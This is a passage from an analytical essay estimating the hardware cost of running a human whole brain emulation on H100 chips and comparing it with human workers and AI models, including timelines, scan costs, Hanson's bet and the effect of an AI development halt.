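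Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, whether or not it is active, and the plasticity that lets an emulation learn roughly doubles the data. Even at reduced numerical precision, the total is about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 chips. The memo's central estimate is 20,000, because it assumes the emulation can omit many of its weakest synapses.

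At $2 an hour each, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The memo concludes that the chips could run the emulation at up to five times human speed, so an hour of the emulation's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, which makes the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

This hardware could not, at any price, run Hanson's ems that think a thousand times faster than people. The computer would have to finish each step in a tenth of a microsecond, but a message between chips takes about a microsecond.

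### Checking the estimate

The memo takes its figures for each neuron and synapse from the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, who were more optimistic about hardware. They compared the same model with Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, and estimated that it had about seven times the necessary speed. But H100s reach that speed only on the large, regular multiplications that AI uses. By the memo's figures, Colossus would run a brain model at about half the necessary speed if it didn't use event-driven software.

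Zanichelli and colleagues warn that event-driven software saves less computing when a large network is very active. Human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, and some in the cortex reach 10 or 20 during a task. But even if every neuron fired ten times a second, total computing would rise by only about half, because updating the neurons would still account for most of it.

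The fivefold speed looks too optimistic, however. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, a chip has to read and rewrite about 64 bytes. If 100 trillion synapses remain after the weakest are removed, and each receives one spike a second, running at human speed requires moving about 6 million gigabytes a second. A cluster of 20,000 H100s can move 60 million, but the memo estimates that it would reach only 10 to 30 percent of that rate because the data are so scattered. The emulation would then run at one to three times human speed, and even at three times, an hour of work would cost about $13,000 rather than $8,000.

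Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without its weakest synapses. An emulation that learns might need them, since later learning could strengthen a synapse that is weak today. If it has to keep them all, the cost doubles to $80,000 an hour.

H100s are a poor choice for this job, however. In the memo's central case, about 5,000 of them could do all the computing at human speed, and the other 15,000 are needed only for their memory. A computer designed for emulation would have more memory and fewer processors. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, already has 5.4 million gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold at least one emulation.

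### How long until an emulation costs no more than a person?

In 2004 a leading supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator, had 10,000 gigabytes of memory. El Capitan has 540 times as much, which works out at growth of 37 percent a year over two decades. If the amount of hardware that a dollar buys improved at the same rate, the time until an emulation cost as little as a person would be:

years = ln(emulation's cost / person's cost) / ln(1.37)

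This gives 12 years if the emulation now costs 40 times as much as a person, and 17 years if it costs 200 times as much. But the 37 percent is the yearly growth in the memory of the largest machines, and some of that growth may have come from spending more on each machine. At 20 percent a year, it would take 20 to 29 years.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the amount of detail in the model, assuming that the emulation runs at human speed and hardware improves by 37 percent a year.

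| What the computer runs | H100s | Cost per hour | Years until it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program as capable as a brain, at 10^15 operations a second | 8 | $16 | 0 |
| Five compartments per neuron, most synapses removed | 10,000 | $20,000 | 15 |
| Five compartments, some synapses removed | 20,000 | $40,000 | 17 |
| Five compartments, all synapses kept | 40,000 | $80,000 | 19 |
| 200 compartments, all synapses kept | 92,000 | $185,000 | 22 |
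| Five compartments, every synapse updated at every step | 400,000 to 1 million | $0.8 million to $2 million | 26 to 29 |

The top row is for a program that is not an emulation, and its figure is an estimate, cited in the memo, of the computing needed to do what a brain does by any method. The row with 200 compartments is extrapolated from the memo's figures and is included because Zanichelli and colleagues think a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

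A tenfold error in the cost moves the date by only about seven years, so even a rough estimate is useful, except for an emulation that has to track single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest estimate was 10^30 operations a second, which no foreseeable computer could provide.

Simplifying the neurons would not help much, since the computer must still store every synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with the simplest neurons would need about half as much memory as one with five-compartment neurons. Leaving out parts of the brain that a desk worker hardly uses would also save a smaller share of the memory than their share of the neurons. The cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but the neocortex has most of the synapses.

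The cost also depends on when emulation arrives. If the first human emulation came in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic estimate, 22 years of 37 percent annual improvement would have cut the cost from $40,000 an hour to about $40. If powerful AI helped scientists build one by 2031, it would still cost about $8,000 an hour. Early emulations would therefore be too expensive to replace many people, and by the time emulations were cheap, they would probably have to compete with AI that had improved for decades.

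### The cost of the scan

In *WBE*, a workshop talk on what he calls the economic parity challenge, Cannell (2023) adds the cost of scanning the brain and processing the images to the cost of running the emulation. He argues that emulated workers make economic sense only if the total is no higher than the cost of human-level AI. He compares imaging a brain to training an AI system because the owner pays for either once and can then make any number of copies.

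Suppose the first emulation cost $20 billion to develop and its owner ran 1,000 copies around the clock for five years. The development cost would add about $460 to each hour of work, which is small next to $40,000. With a million copies, it would add less than 50 cents. This upfront cost therefore matters most when running costs are low and few copies are in use, or when the owner wants emulations of many different people, each of whom needs a separate scan.

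Cannell also mentions people who want emulation as a way to survive death. They might pay for a scan even if the copy never earned anything, so the parity condition applies only to emulations built as workers.

### What the same chips could do instead

According to the memo, 20,000 H100s could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could run 200 copies.

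The memo also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. An AI model can do it for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, which is about a million times as expensive. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because an AI agent working on a hard problem produces far more text than its final answer. But even if the AI wrote a thousand times as much text, it would cost less than $100, which is less than a thousandth of the emulation's cost.

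A person can often keep a job even when a machine is better at it, because the machine is worth more doing something else. Emulations don't have this protection, because they would use chips that could run AI instead, whereas a human brain can't run other software. The owner of 20,000 chips could run either one emulation or more than a thousand AI workers, so the emulation would be worth running only if it earned more than all of them together.

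The difference is just as large in the growth models. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations if they used every chip. At three times human speed, they would do the work of 6,000 people. Adding that work to the efforts of the world's roughly 10 million human researchers would make technology only about 0.02 percent more advanced in the long run, assuming an r of 0.32. Trammell and Korinek calculated that the chips of early 2026 could run 10 million virtual researchers, but only if the software were as efficient as a brain. An emulation is far less efficient because it uses most of its resources to reproduce biology.

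### Why most people expect AI first

According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), people had generally expected emulation to take a long time, but the date of human-level AI was so uncertain that emulation might still have come first. Rapid progress in AI then led many to expect human-level AI much sooner, and some asked whether a large effort could speed up emulation enough to catch up. About thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss this.

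Robert McIntyre of the start-up Nectome suggested there that scientists might upload a human brain within five years, after a scan that cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has a complete connectome even of a mouse, and the memo puts the cost of scanning a human brain with fast microscopes at about $4 billion.

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), then at Oxford University, presented a plan for uploading people within ten years. In a later discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant thinks the main obstacle is labelling the many proteins in neurons' membranes so that a microscope can tell them apart. The participant also makes the usual argument that an emulation can leave out slower machinery, such as the chemical marks that regulate genes, because people react too quickly to depend on it. This is a good argument about quick thinking,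 but learning takes hours or days, long enough for genes to matter.

Funding also favours AI. By the memo's estimates, emulation research receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. AI developers can also test most of their ideas on a computer, while brain researchers have to prepare tissue, grow cells and wait for animals to learn.

The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. This forecast may be too cautious, since AI already does much of the research at leading laboratories. By comparison, Schons writes on the website for Zanichelli and colleagues' survey that he now finds human-scale emulation plausible within his lifetime.

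### How soon could AI build an emulation?

Human-level AI would make some parts of emulation research almost free, including tracing neurons and designing experiments. Other steps would remain slow:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Measure how neurons change as they learn | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, no matter how skilled the scientist is. The steps also have to happen mostly in order, because scanning a human brain destroys it and nobody would want to do that before the method worked in mice. The memo concludes that the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

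That could still be too fast. A project that scanned a human brain in three months would need about 64,000 fast microscopes, four times as many as for a one-year scan, and somebody would have to build them while the earlier steps were under way. Testing would also take time, because errors in learning might appear only after months. At three times human speed, running an emulation for one year of its own life would take four months and cost nearly $120 million. A cautious team might also emulate monkeys before people.

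Even a delay of one or two years would leave the first emulation competing with AI that had already passed human level.

### Hanson's case and his bet

Hanson has bet the forecaster Matthew Barnett that ems will come before human-level AI designed without copying a brain. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2024, 71 people had answered, and their combined forecast was a 3 percent chance that Hanson would win.

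Hanson's main argument, that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, was strong when AI researchers tried to program intelligence by hand. But developers can now train AI without understanding how intelligence works either, and they don't need a brain scan to do it.

Hanson's historical argument is less sensitive to recent progress in AI. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he projects that the next jump in growth will come sometime in the next century or so, which leaves plenty of time for emulation. But designed AI could cause such a jump too.

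Ems would matter most if AI stalled just short of human level. Suppose AI could do 95 percent of research but kept failing at the rest, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Those tasks would be weak links, and wages for them could become very high. An em could do them because it would have all of a person's mental skills, including those engineers didn't know how to reproduce. But people with the same skills could be hired for $200 an hour, so ems at today's estimated cost would be useful only where qualified people were scarce, or where a task needed a single worker to think faster than a human can.

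### Could a compressed emulation compete?

Engineers could also make an emulation much cheaper through *distillation*, which means training a smaller program to predict what the emulation does without simulating every synapse. If the smaller program needed only 10^15 operations a second, it would cost about $16 an hour, far less than a professional.

The memo's guess is that a small program could learn to imitate the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at a reasonable cost. Imitating how someone's beliefs and skills develop over years is much harder, because the full emulation might have to live through those years to produce the training data.

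Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. At $40,000 an hour, a year of an emulation's life would cost about $350 million, less than a tenth of the memo's estimate for the scan. Ten years of experience would take more than three years to generate even at three times human speed, although copies could have different experiences in parallel. If emulations can suffer, making one live for years just to produce data would also be a serious moral problem.

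A program that learned only to match the emulation's behaviour would be a brain simulation, so it might fail in situations its training did not cover. It would also have to compete with AI that engineers had trained directly for the job, and that AI would not include the parts of a chemist's brain unrelated to chemistry.

### If AI development stopped

Emulation would have a better chance if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. If the halt came before human-level AI, emulation researchers would have less help from AI, and governments might have to maintain the halt for decades. If it came just afterwards, existing AI could help build an emulation in a year or so.

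Even a 12-month emulation project could outlast a halt. The memo considers a halt that has the same chance of collapsing each month it remains in force. If such a halt lasted 12 months on average, it would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving until the project finished. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if they would be, a 10 percent chance that politics would permit a halt. The chance of both is 1 percent, though both 10 percent figures are guesses.

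A halt might also restrict emulations. Governments would probably enforce it by controlling large clusters of AI chips, and an emulation would need such a cluster. To allow emulations, they would have to make an exception for brain models and find a way to check that nobody was using the chips for AI.

### What would be left for emulations

If AI does research more cheaply, emulations keep an advantage only where a particular person is needed. A company might want the judgement of a retired founder, or a family might want a relative back. Some people hope to put copies of trusted individuals in charge of important decisions, because a copy would start with human values.

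The memo gives three reasons to doubt even this last use. Small changes in brain chemistry can alter someone's personality, so an imperfect emulation could behave like a person who was drunk or mentally ill. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Living people can also make those decisions with help from AI, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

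Emulations could still be valuable to brain science, because researchers want to study the biological detail that makes them inefficient workers. A neuroscientist might pay $40,000 for an hour-long experiment that would be impossible in a living person, but a chemistry company would have little reason to pay that for an hour of routine lab planning.
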